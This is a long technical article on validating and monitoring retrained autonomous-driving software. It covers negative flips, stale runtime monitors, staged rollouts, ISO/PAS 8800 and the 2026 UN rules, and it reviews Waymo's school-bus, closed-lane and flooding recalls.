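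The seventh rule matters because the group names can mislead. In five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples were of the type the group is named after. The training samples for the pickup and drop-off group showed only car parks, while nearly all of its test scenes showed pickup and drop-off areas.

The researchers also simulated the updates by rearranging existing logs without regard to the order in which they were recorded, and tested no system in service. The main test used 56 scenarios and could reliably detect only changes of about 0.17 or more in PlanTF's score, so it cannot rule out small improvements. Results from a larger test with 630 scenarios were in the same direction. All eight final versions from the main runs scored below their deployed checkpoints, including Diffusion Planner with replay, which scored 0.820 against 0.851. In separate runs with another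 kind of small add-on network, a few versions scored higher than their deployed checkpoints, by at most 0.022 in the main score.

The results show that an update can make a system fail in many scenarios it previously handled, even while common measures look stable or improve. They do not show that retraining usually makes cars worse, because a carmaker would choose its data more carefully, tune the training and reject bad versions.

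### Why an old threshold stops working

Many runtime monitors read the internal signals of the network they watch, so retraining the network can change their results. A distance-based monitor, for example, stores the average features of the training data. If retraining shifts the features and the monitor keeps the old average, it can misclassify an ordinary road as unfamiliar. Engineers can recompute the average, but this does not fully restore the monitor.

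*TOOD* (ElAraby, Nashed and Paull, 2026) tracked novelty detection while image classifiers learned new classes in stages. In one experiment, a network learned ten classes of small photographs, two at a time. It continued to classify the first two classes well, but its ability to distinguish them from unknown objects fell by 35 AUROC points. The experiment used the energy score with its sign reversed, so that familiar images score higher. At first, images of the first two classes scored about 18 and unknown images scored between 6 and 8. By the last stage, scores for the first two classes had fallen to about 6. A monitor with a threshold of 12 would have separated familiar from unknown images at the start, but would later have rejected most images of those two classes.

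Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the two sets of scores now overlap. The researchers identified two causes for the loss of novelty detection. Training on new classes made the network's outputs for old classes smaller in comparison. The new classes also filled parts of the feature space that had been empty, and the typical distance from an unknown image to the nearest familiar one shrank by about 28%. Feature shift does not explain the loss, because across the learning methods it correlated strongly with lost accuracy (*r* = 0.88) but only weakly with lost novelty detection (*r* = 0.37, which could be chance).

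ElAraby and colleagues' remedy calculates a separate energy score for each group of classes and rescales it with stored examples, without retraining. It recovered most of the loss for the first two classes. The simpler of two versions raised the average AUROC over all classes and stages by 0.2 to 8.1 points, depending on the learning method, but it cannot reopen space that new classes have filled. The experiments added new outputs at every stage, so a driving network that keeps the same list of classes might lose less, but they did not test that case, or driving.

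Another option is to give the monitor its own network and keep that network fixed. *LargeMonitor* (2026) detects changes in incoming data with a separate frozen image encoder, so updating the main model does not change the features the monitor uses. Such a monitor still measures only how new the data is, not whether it is dangerous.

### When the alarm disappears before the danger does

Adding a condition to the training data changes what counts as unfamiliar. In its tests, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) treats the next group of classes as unknown before each learning step and requires the model to recognise them afterwards. Bogdoll likewise observes that anomalies stop being anomalies once developers include them in training. A monitor that measures novelty should therefore stop flagging a condition after the model has been trained on it. This becomes a safety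 problem if the car has learned to recognise the condition but not to drive safely in it.

Suppose a car behaves dangerously in 10% of its encounters with a new kind of delivery robot, and the monitor flags 90% of all encounters. If alarms are equally likely in safe and dangerous encounters, 1% of encounters are dangerous and raise no alarm. The developer then trains the car on recordings of the robots. Dangerous behaviour falls to 4%, but the monitor now flags only 5% of encounters, so 3.8% are dangerous and raise no alarm, almost four times as many as before. The developer should keep a specific check for the robots, such as a minimum distance, until tests show that the car handles them safely.

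A monitor may raise fewer alarms after an update because the car handles a condition better, because the condition has become familiar, or because the monitor no longer matches the updated network. Fewer alarms alone are therefore not evidence of safer driving.

Monitors also influence what the next version learns, because their alarms determine which recordings reach the developer. If two dangerous conditions each occur 1,000 times a year, and the monitor catches 50% of the cases of one and 1% of the other, the developer receives 500 recordings of the first and 10 of the second. Retraining then concentrates on the first condition. If the developer also trains the next monitor on these recordings, the second condition may become even harder to detect. Random recordings and outside complaints help correct this imbalance.

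### When every car learns for itself

Using a whole fleet's mileage as evidence in a safety case relies on the cars running the same software. The invented developer's 3,000 cars drive 54 million km in 30 days, and suppose no hazardous event occurs. If they all run one frozen checkpoint, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one event per 18 million km. If each car has learned its own version, each version has only 18,000 km of evidence, and the limit is one event per 6,000 km. If each car's version also changes every night, each version has 600 km, and the limit is one event per 200 km.

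The true loss of evidence may be smaller, because versions that started from the same checkpoint probably share many strengths and weaknesses. But the developer would have to show how similar they are, and the negative flips between PlanTF's versions suggest that this is hard. Engineers would also need the exact weights that a car used during an event. Without the weights, they could not replay the event with the same software or tell which other cars had the same problem.

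Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, tested a system that continues to learn after its initial training and asks an expert for help. A world model predicts the next few moments and produces two signals. "Fear" combines the predicted chance of a safety violation, *c*, with the model's uncertainty, *σ*:

*F* = *βc* + (1 − *β*)*σ*.

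"Curiosity" is the difference between what the model predicted and what happened. An expert takes control when *F* exceeds a threshold, and the takeover becomes training data. High curiosity lowers the threshold, so the expert takes over more readily in unfamiliar situations.

The threshold rises again as the surroundings become familiar. With invented limits of 0.4 and 0.8, the threshold might be 0.44 in a new scene and 0.76 after many visits. A fear value of 0.6 would then trigger a takeover on the first visit but not after many visits, although the predicted danger is the same. In one of the simulations, takeovers and collisions both declined. The decline in collisions shows that the driving improved, which fewer takeovers alone would not have shown.

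In 100 simulated test scenarios with deliberately dangerous traffic, the system collided in 13% of runs, compared with 44% for a standard reinforcement learning method. In another simulated experiment, the car switched to a new route after 1,000 practice drives and adapted faster than the alternatives. Training ended on the second route, so the experiment did not measure how much the car had forgotten about the first. The expert for the second route was a driving policy already trained on it, and such an expert may not exist for an unknown hazardous scenario.

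The physical test used a small indoor robot that moved at about 0.4 m/s. In one task, an obstacle vehicle repeatedly crossed its path, and the robot went through nine cycles of driving and fine-tuning. The expert usually stopped abruptly, but the robot gradually learned to pass behind the obstacle. In the final comparison, it succeeded in all 20 attempts at each of four tasks. For a single task, 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

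This design also has a feedback loop. If a dangerous situation produces little fear, there is no takeover and so no correction. Even after a takeover, the system weights the expert's action by its own estimate of how good that action was. If it wrongly rates driving through the cones two points higher than the expert's lane change, the correction gets a weight of e⁻² ≈ 0.14 instead of 1. Hu and colleagues warn that the fear signal may be wrong when sensors are badly degraded or the scene is highly unusual, and that the method does not guarantee safety.

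### Adding new objects without changing the old network

Shoeb and colleagues describe a more contained form of learning in their work on adaptive networks. Their base network labels every pixel of a street image with one of 19 classes. When its novelty detector finds an unknown object, a user decides whether the network should learn it. If so, software searches unlabelled recordings for similar objects, using a text query or an example image. It then trains a small extra head for the new class while the original weights stay frozen.

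The researchers added 16 classes, including scooters, dogs and concrete barriers. They measured intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area they cover. The new classes averaged 77.8%, compared with 80.3% for the original ones, but individual classes ranged from 95.3% for trash cans to 54.6% for crutches. Scooters reached only 61.0%, although the novelty detector is meant to stop flagging them.

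Freezing the original weights prevents forgetting, but it doesn't rule out negative flips. The new heads compete with the old ones to label each pixel, so some pixels of a pedestrian carrying an umbrella might be assigned to the new umbrella class. To reduce this, training includes a term that pushes new classes away from old ones. Each head also adds about 1.3 million parameters, so sixteen separate heads would add about 21 million to a network of 32 million. The researchers suggest training several classes together to save space.

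The method would let users customise their cars for particular surroundings. Two cars of the same model could then recognise different objects, which would again make evidence from across the fleet harder to combine. A developer could avoid this by collecting the requests, training the new heads centrally and sending all cars the same tested version.

### Why freezing the model is not enough

The strongest reason for a car's AI to keep learning is that roads change. Shoeb and colleagues point out that treating an unknown object with extra caution becomes impractical once it is a regular part of traffic. The danger can also grow while the car's abilities stay the same. If a frozen model behaves dangerously in one of every 100,000 encounters with an electric scooter and scooters become 50 times as common, the car creates 50 times as many of these hazards per kilometre. Older test drives would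 underestimate the risk because they included so few scooters.

The experiments with PlanTF and Diffusion Planner could not measure how much a deployed checkpoint gets worse as roads change, because the training and test logs came from the same dataset and the roads did not change between updates. A developer can measure this by running the deployed checkpoint on new recordings every month and checking whether its pass rate falls. The developer then has to test the update on both those recordings and the older scenarios, since testing only on old scenarios would favour the deployed checkpoint, and testing only on recent recordings could miss older scenarios that the update no longer handles.

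## Approving an update and watching it in service

The invented developer now has a retrained model that follows the cones instead of the old paint. Before the model replaces the deployed checkpoint, engineers need to find out what it does worse. They can work through seven steps:

1. State what changed.
2. Rerun the scenario catalogue on both the update and the deployed checkpoint.
3. Examine every negative flip.
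4. Recalibrate the monitors.
5. Run the update in shadow mode.
6. Release it to a few cars, then to more.
7. Withdraw it if it meets conditions that the developer wrote down before the release.

### What changed, and what counts as good enough

The statement of changes covers recordings, labels, training settings, network weights, code, thresholds and maps. It should also name every module that uses a changed module's output, because a new detector can make an unchanged planner fail.

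Components that the functional-safety analysis rated as uncritical can still contribute to hazards. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hands-off driving, in which the driver may let go of the wheel but remains responsible. Under ISO 26262, unintended activation of this function received the lowest rating, which brings no special safety requirements. A SOTIF analysis still found that if the perception software wrongly judges the road to be within the ODD, the driver may let go just when the car needs steering. An update to that software therefore needs the full set of tests, whatever its rating.

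Both versions should run in the same simulator with the same settings, because a change in the simulator could otherwise look like a change in the driving. The developer also has to decide in advance what result is good enough. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO 21448 bases acceptance on principles such as "at least as good as the existing system" and "positive risk balance", meaning that the benefits outweigh any new risks. Developers then break the overall criterion down into targets for each class of scenario.

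Suppose the overall limit is one hazardous event per 10 million km, and the developer allocates a hundredth of that, one event per billion km, to lane closures with misleading road markings. If the cars meet such a closure once per million km, they may enter the closed lane at no more than one closure in 1,000. Engineers would need about 3,000 varied test runs without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the cars meet this target. Setting separate targets for different situations prevents a large improvement in car parks from hiding worse performance at roadworks.

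### A clean result on 720 scenarios

The catalogue consists largely of scenarios that someone found interesting, so it is a poor guide to how often the update will fail in ordinary driving. To estimate that rate, engineers need a panel of scenarios drawn at random from those the fleet encounters. Suppose the panel has 720 scenarios and the update produces no new failures. By the rule of three, new failures could still occur in up to about 0.4% of such scenarios (3/720) at 95% confidence. A single new failure would raise this limit to about 0.66%.

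If a car meets a comparable scenario every 10 km, 0.4% means one new failure per 2,400 km. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 300 km a day (half the distance assumed earlier), could have 375 new failures a day. Many might be harmless, but the panel cannot rule out that some are harmful. Showing that new failures occur less than once per million kilometres would take 300,000 scenarios.

If engineers retrain until the new failures disappear, they have fitted the update to the panel's 720 scenarios, and finding no new failures there is only weak evidence about how it will behave in others. They should therefore replace part of the panel for each release.

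Engineers can rerun each negative flip 100 times on each version, with small variations in speed and position. If the deployed checkpoint fails 45 runs and the update fails 55, the scenario was already borderline. If the counts are 2 and 90, the update has lost an ability. Engineers then look for the cause and for other scenarios that share it. They can reject the update, restrict the ODD, or accept the flip and record why. They might accept a flip that makes the car stop half a metre further from a kerb, but not one that makes it change lanes into faster traffic because of cones stacked on the shoulder.

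### Monitors and shadow mode

Engineers have to wait until the weights are final before they recalibrate the monitors. They then set the thresholds the same way as for the old version. They can also test the monitors on the negative flips, which are mistakes the update introduced. If the monitors raise an alarm in only three of 20 dangerous flips, the car has little protection against similar flips that the tests missed.

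Shadow mode is well suited to finding negative flips because the deployed checkpoint handles those cases correctly and the update does not, so the two versions should choose differently. The 3,000 cars cover 3.6 million km in four days, which gives them a 97% chance of meeting a condition that occurs once per million kilometres. The cars need enough computing power to run both versions. Shadow mode also cannot reveal a hazard that builds up through the update's own actions, such as drifting slightly closer to a truck every second.

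### Releasing in stages

Some hazards will appear only when the update controls a car. Suppose an update adds a hazard that occurs once per million kilometres, and the developer first releases the update to 100 cars that each drive 300 km a day, or 30,000 km a day in total. The chance of at least one event in *t* days is 1 − e^(−0.03*t*), which reaches 95% after about 100 days. If the developer releases an update every month, each version runs for only 30 days, and the chance falls to 59%. If all twelve updates in a year added such a hazard, about five of the hazards would go unnoticed in the 100-car stage.

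A larger fleet encounters the hazard sooner but exposes more people to it. The last column of the table assumes engineers need seven days after the first event to confirm the problem and stop the update.

| Cars with the update | Days for a 95% chance of an event | Chance of an event in 30 days | Expected further events in those seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 59% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 2.1 |
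| 3,000 | 3.3 | Over 99.9% | 6.3 |

A small first stage is most useful against common hazards. If the update fails once per 50,000 km, 100 cars have their first failure after less than two days on average, and about four more follow in the next seven days. If all 3,000 cars were running the update, 126 more would follow in those seven days. A developer could therefore run the update on 100 cars for ten days and then on 1,000 for another ten. The two stages have a 96% chance of encountering the hazard that occurs once per million kilometres, in 20 days instead of 100 days.

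These figures assume that the developer recognises every event. If triage keeps only 27% of the relevant clips, as in the improved version of the earlier example, the 100 days become 370. The figures also assume that the first cars drive in the same conditions as the rest, so the developer should spread the first group across regions, road types and times of day.

When an update fixes a known hazard, a cautious rollout leaves the hazardous version in use for longer. The deployed checkpoint enters a closed lane about once every 2 million km. During a 100-day trial of the update on 100 cars, the other 2,900 would together enter closed lanes more than 40 times. The developer can avoid choosing between a careful trial and a quick fix by barring the old version from freeways with night roadworks until every car has the update.

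### When to withdraw

The developer should write the conditions for withdrawing an update before releasing it, because a team that has worked on an update for weeks will find reasons to keep it. One confirmed case of hazardous behaviour that the previous checkpoint would have avoided may be enough to withdraw the update. For frequent but less serious events, the condition has to state how many justify withdrawal.

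The early stages of a rollout can reveal large problems but not modest ones. Suppose the deployed checkpoint brakes hard once per 100,000 km. In the first ten days, the 100 cars with the update drive 300,000 km and should brake hard about three times if the rate is unchanged. Withdrawing the update at eight or more events would reject an unchanged rate about 1% of the time, but would catch a doubled rate only about a quarter of the time. The second stage covers 3 million km, where 30 events would be normal. Withdrawing at 44 or more has a similar false-alarm rate and catches almost every doubling.

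A sharp rise or fall in the number of monitor alarms should also stop the rollout until engineers can explain it. A fault in data collection should stop it too, because cars that upload nothing appear to have no problems.

Going back to the old version can be unsafe, because it brings back the hazard that the update fixed and the old network needs its own monitor thresholds and planner settings. For the lane closure, a safer response might be to restore the old version and bar it from operating in roadworks.

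### How much the old version's record counts

The strongest reason to reuse test drives and service data from the deployed checkpoint is that they may have taken years to collect, and frequent updates leave no time to start again. The emergency braking example earlier required about 30 million km without an event. Even with the update in all 3,000 cars, driving that far would take 33 days, longer than the month before the next update, and the public would bear the risk in the meantime. Another reason is that most of the car stays the same between releases.

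The objection to carrying over a safe driving record after an update is that the record applies only to the weights that produced it, and no part of a neural network is guaranteed to stay the same. In the experiments with PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, updates caused new failures in scenarios unrelated to the new training data.

The two positions can be combined in a calculation. A scenario that the update fails is either one that the old version also failed or a negative flip, so

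rate of the update ≤ rate of the old version + rate of negative flips.

Suppose the deployed checkpoint has driven 54 million km without a hazardous event, which puts an upper limit of one per 18 million km on its rate of such events. If the only evidence about negative flips is the panel of 720, the limit on their rate is one per 2,400 km, and the old record adds almost nothing. If four days in shadow mode also produced no hazardous disagreement, the limit on flips falls to one per 1.2 million km. The limit for the update is then about one per 1.1 million km, with at least 90% confidence because each of the two limits could be wrong. This holds only if shadow mode would have shown the new hazards. The usefulness of the old record therefore depends on how well the two versions have been compared, and money spent on a better comparison may lower the limit more than money spent on further mileage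 with the old version.

Another approach, called a power prior, counts each old kilometre as a fraction of a new one. If the fraction is 10%, the 54 million km count as 5.4 million and the limit is one event per 1.8 million km. The result depends on this fraction, so the developer would have to justify it, for example by showing how much the failure rate changed in earlier updates.

Some evidence does not depend on the weights at all:

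| Evidence | Can it count for the update? |
|---|---|
| How often misleading closures occur | Yes, until roads or working practices change |
| Braking distances and sensor range | Yes, if the hardware and its settings are the same |
| Checks that the simulator is realistic | Partly, because the new network may respond to different details in the images |
| Distance driven without a hazardous event | Only as far as the comparison of versions supports it |
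| Monitor thresholds and detection rates | No, if the monitor reads signals from the retrained network |

Reuse also allows performance to decline slowly. If each of twelve updates in a year could add failures in 0.4% of scenarios compared with the one before, the total could reach about 5%. Comparing each update with a fixed older version as well as its predecessor would show the trend.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for after release

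ISO/PAS 8800, the AI safety specification, covers this cycle in clause 14, "Measures during operation". The August 2024 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), divides the clause into activities that the invented developer could apply as follows.

| Activity in clause 14 | Application to the lane closure |
|---|---|
| Planning for operation | Name the people who watch the indicators and can withdraw an update |
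| Field data collection | Save a clip when camera and lidar disagree about cones |
| Field risk evaluation | Estimate how often cars enter closed lanes and how often crews are working there |
| Countermeasures | Bar the cars from night roadworks |
| Retraining and revalidation | Train on closures, then test for negative flips and stale monitors |
| Re-approval and redeployment | Have a responsible person accept the evidence, then release in stages |

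The clause also has a section on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, the AI system's equivalent of a safety case. The argument can become invalid even if the system is not updated, for example when electric scooters become common.

*Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) places the clause within the wider specification, where Clauses 7 to 15 contain 49 binding requirements. The assurance argument runs through the whole lifecycle, and if it proves invalid at any point, developers return to the safety requirements. A field finding can therefore lead to retraining or to a change in what the surrounding system must do, such as adding a lidar rule that ignores paint.

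The specification leaves much of the method open. Zafar and colleagues, whose 2024 framework the thesis reviews, acknowledge that it gives only high-level guidance, without specific activities. A developer who follows the headings of clause 14 still has to choose the panel size, the length of each stage and the limits for withdrawal.

### Fitting the specification into frequent releases

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld wrote their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, in partnership with IBM. They studied how carmakers can follow ISO/PAS 8800 while using continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD), in which software automatically builds, tests and delivers each change. They interviewed twelve practitioners and researchers, used the answers to draw up guidelines and diagrams, and asked six more people to evaluate the diagrams.

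Some of the interviewees knew the specification, but their organisations largely lacked formal procedures for following it. Problems arose throughout the release process. Interviewees said that standards did not match real work, which made verification more burdensome and led to shortcuts. The many combinations of hardware and software added to the testing. The interviewees were open to using AI tools for safety work but insisted on human involvement because people remain accountable for the result.

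The thesis recommends treating conformance as part of development, not as a check at the end. A late check is especially expensive for AI. If an assessor finds a gap in the training data after the model is finished, the developer may have to collect new recordings, retrain the network and repeat the tests. In the seven steps above, software can run the catalogue and list the negative flips for every candidate, while people judge the flips and approve the release.

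Eighteen interviews can show what kinds of problem exist but not how common they are across the industry, and the researchers relied on interviewees' accounts instead of observing releases. Their diagrams cover only clauses 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12, so the study offers little direct guidance on clause 14. This gap is consistent with a 2021 survey by Ashmore and colleagues, cited in the thesis, which found assurance methods least mature for deployment and named the continuous updating of deployed models as a particularly open challenge.

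### The UN rules of June 2026

ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The rules that WP.29 adopted in June 2026 carry more legal weight and come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which authorities approve vehicle types. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

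Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, established the GTR by consensus on 24 June 2026, and three others abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The GTR does not bind manufacturers directly. Each party is expected to start bringing some or all of a GTR into its national rules, and must explain in writing if it decides that it cannot, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

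Sources conflict on when Regulation No. 185 takes effect. In June, UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation is considered adopted and enters into force the same day. The earliest date is therefore about 30 January 2027.

The two texts share their technical approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that strict pass-or-fail tests carry less weight in both than the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and what it monitors and reports once the vehicles are on the road. The safety management system is the company's set of processes for finding and controlling risks, which authorities audit. The safety case is supported by simulation, track tests and real-world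 driving. This emphasis is sensible for unknown hazardous scenarios, because a fixed test can contain only scenarios that its designers thought of.

The GTR also leaves a lot to judgement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, supported it but objected that the draft gave no guidance on how many scenarios are sufficient. The group also warned that extensive documentation could freeze specifications and slow down updates. A careful developer would need some of this documentation anyway, such as the statement of changes and the list of negative flips. The objection is stronger where a small change to the ODD would require full recertification.

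### Which events to report, and when

The rules require reports on "occurrences", and the early 2026 draft distinguished critical from significant ones. According to the Alliance, the draft's thresholds included an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance considered both too broad, since a bandage from a pharmacy might count as medical attention and a minor impact can disable a sensor.

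These thresholds may be too narrow for unknown hazards. The hypothetical car that hits a few cones, for example, injures nobody and keeps driving. Another category in the rules, performance issues that pose an unreasonable risk, could cover this case. A proposed explanation of the category in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes performance limitations that affect the driving task within the declared ODD. Under that explanation, the developer might have to report the lane closure once it recognised the danger, even without a crash.

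In April 2026, China proposed deleting "collision" as an example of a system failing to meet its requirements, because other road users cause some collisions and some are unavoidable, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Another proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence, though an analysis need not lead to corrective action. This is reasonable for a single event, but ten reports that each end with "no action" may have the same triggering condition. The analyses should therefore go into the scenario catalogue, where engineers can compare them.

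A report's deadline depends on its type. Annex 3 of the UN Regulation and Annex 1 of the GTR sort occurrences by report type, and the guidance provides separate templates for short-term and periodic reports. Developers should take the deadlines from the final texts (WP.29/2026/137 for the Regulation and WP.29/2026/139 for the GTR) and from national law, since summaries of the drafts can be out of date. In the US, an order described in the Federal Register already requires reports of the most severe crashes within five days and reports of less severe ones monthly.

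Regulators are also considering leading indicators. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of these indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.83. Both measures could help reveal an update that makes a car follow others too closely, but they would not flag a car entering an empty closed lane.

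### Approval of the software update itself

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates to vehicles in general and requires the manufacturer to have a certified software update management system. For each update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles concerned, check that the software is compatible with their configuration, and assess and record whether it affects an approved system or the vehicle's safety. An identification number links the software to the approval. If the update changes characteristics that the approval covers, the manufacturer must refer the update to the approval authority before releasing it.

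For updates sent over the air, Regulation No. 156 also requires that a vehicle can return to the earlier software or reach a safe state if installation fails. This protects against an interrupted download but not against a model that installs correctly and drives worse. The regulation makes the first of the seven steps compulsory and requires a record of which car ran which version, but compliance does not show whether the new network has forgotten anything.

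Regulators are still discussing how large a change to an ADS must be before it needs new approval. GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for the next phase of UN work, which begins with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and is due to produce draft amendments by January 2029. A threshold based on the size of the change would be easy to apply but hard to justify, because retraining can alter every weight while barely affecting how the vehicle drives, and a small adapter can do more damage than full retraining. A threshold based on negative flips would reflect the danger more directly, provided the authority could trust the panel of scenarios used to count them.

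## What robotaxi incidents show about monitoring

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, released fixes after its cars drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, but then had more incidents of the same kinds. Any developer would expect its cars to meet school buses and roadworks, but Waymo did not know which variants of these situations its software would handle badly, or how often.

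Much of the evidence comes from recall reports that Waymo filed with NHTSA. Waymo owns all the recalled cars and updates them itself, so a recall can consist of new software or a ban on driving on certain roads. Waymo has sometimes completed the change before filing the report.

### A release that made cars leave school buses too early

Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

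By Waymo's account, this was a regression, because the behaviour first appeared with the new release, although the feature that keeps cars out of the way was older. Each case where the new release failed to wait for a bus that the previous version would have waited for was a negative flip. The feature failed because it received different predictions, much as an unchanged planner can fail when it is given a new detector. Waymo does not mention retraining, so the change may have been a new algorithm.

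Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and continued before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo's field monitoring found this event, which the company later identified as the first known case. In October, engineers investigated a rise in how often the cars passed buses with extended stop arms and found the cause. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, so some cars had driven with the problem for about two months.

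A short road test before release would probably have missed this behaviour around school buses. Waymo knew of 12 related citations over 50 days, and according to NHTSA the fleet drove about two million miles a week, which gives roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The invented developer's 50 test cars would need more than three months to drive that far. The behaviour was more common than the citation rate, since police do not watch every bus stop. Simulating encounters with waiting school buses for each release would have had a better chance of revealing it.

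WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus in September. NHTSA opened its investigation in October because of a media report. Waymo's filing does not give the date its staff first examined the 22 September event, so it is unclear whether the company or the television station recognised the problem first.

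### More school bus incidents after the fix

The Austin school district counted at least five illegal passes after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after Waymo finished installing the update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that most of the incidents occurred after November 2025.

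That finding shows that the problem continued, but it doesn't show that the fix did nothing, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose there were ten incidents a week in the nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and three a week in the roughly 36 school weeks that followed. There would be 90 incidents before the fix and 108 after it, although the weekly rate had fallen by 70%. A growing fleet would add still more incidents after the fix. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but the total number of incidents is hidden from the public. The public can't calculate how the rate changed without that total and the dates of the incidents.

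NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. The fix stopped cars from prioritising traffic flow over waiting for a bus, and made other improvements around school buses. If cars also passed buses for other reasons, those incidents would have continued. In October 2025, Waymo's engineers had noticed an increase in the rate at which cars passed buses, which suggests that some were already doing so before the August release. The fix was therefore plausibly partial, but a wrong diagnosis or a new regression is also possible.

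### Twenty-four entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo's vehicles entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times in 2026, according to its recall reports. The table combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with accounts of the November recall and the California restriction.

| When and where | Entries | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures |
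| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November, US 101 near Burlingame | 3 | Stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that closed a neighbouring lane. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone.

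The two causes call for different remedies. The invented car enters the closed lane because it misreads the road. A car that gives too much weight to other hazards might detect every cone and still enter the closed lane to avoid a merging truck. A rule that keeps the planned path out of closed areas would help that car, but a better cone detector would not. The filing joins the two causes with "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the seven entries each one explains. Engineers could find out by replaying each approach, first without the other hazard and then with the construction zone marked correctly in the planner's input.

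The June update addressed both causes. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and Waymo expanded what its remote staff could do if a car entered one.

The entries nevertheless resumed. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three cars entered lanes that a road crew had closed with cones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) dates these entries to 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back freeway traffic.

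California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department's spokesperson pointed out that the latest incidents happened after similar ones in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It is keeping driverless cars off freeways while it works on a remedy.

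The recurrence shows that the June remedy was insufficient. It may have covered too few kinds of closure, or Waymo may have misjudged the cause. The published accounts do not attribute the autumn entries to a new release, so there is no basis for calling them a regression, unlike the school bus incidents. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the November recall also covers the sixth. If sixth-generation cars made many of the autumn entries, the June remedy may have worked better than it appears from the total.

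### Several cars, the same mistake

Fifteen of the 24 entries took place on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software tend to fail at the same closure, as in Koopman's example of robotaxis in a power cut. With a fast monitor, Waymo could have kept its other cars away after the first entry on each of those days, preventing up to 12 of the 15. The true number depends on how much time separated the entries and whether they happened at the same closures.

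A rule that restricts cars only after a cluster of incidents comes too late for the cars in that cluster. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began its meetings about Phoenix on 20 April, nine days after the first entry and one day after the next five. Staff below the committee may have examined the first event earlier. Even so, the sequence supports restricting the cars after a single confirmed entry, at least until engineers know how likely another is.

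### Correct detection, wrong response

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. A novelty detector would have added little, because the software had already detected the potential hazard and the insufficiency was in its decision to continue.

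Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the ODD before anyone had developed a final remedy. The restriction protects people only where Waymo can predict flooding. A burst pipe on a dry day, for example, might flood a road that the weather controls leave open.

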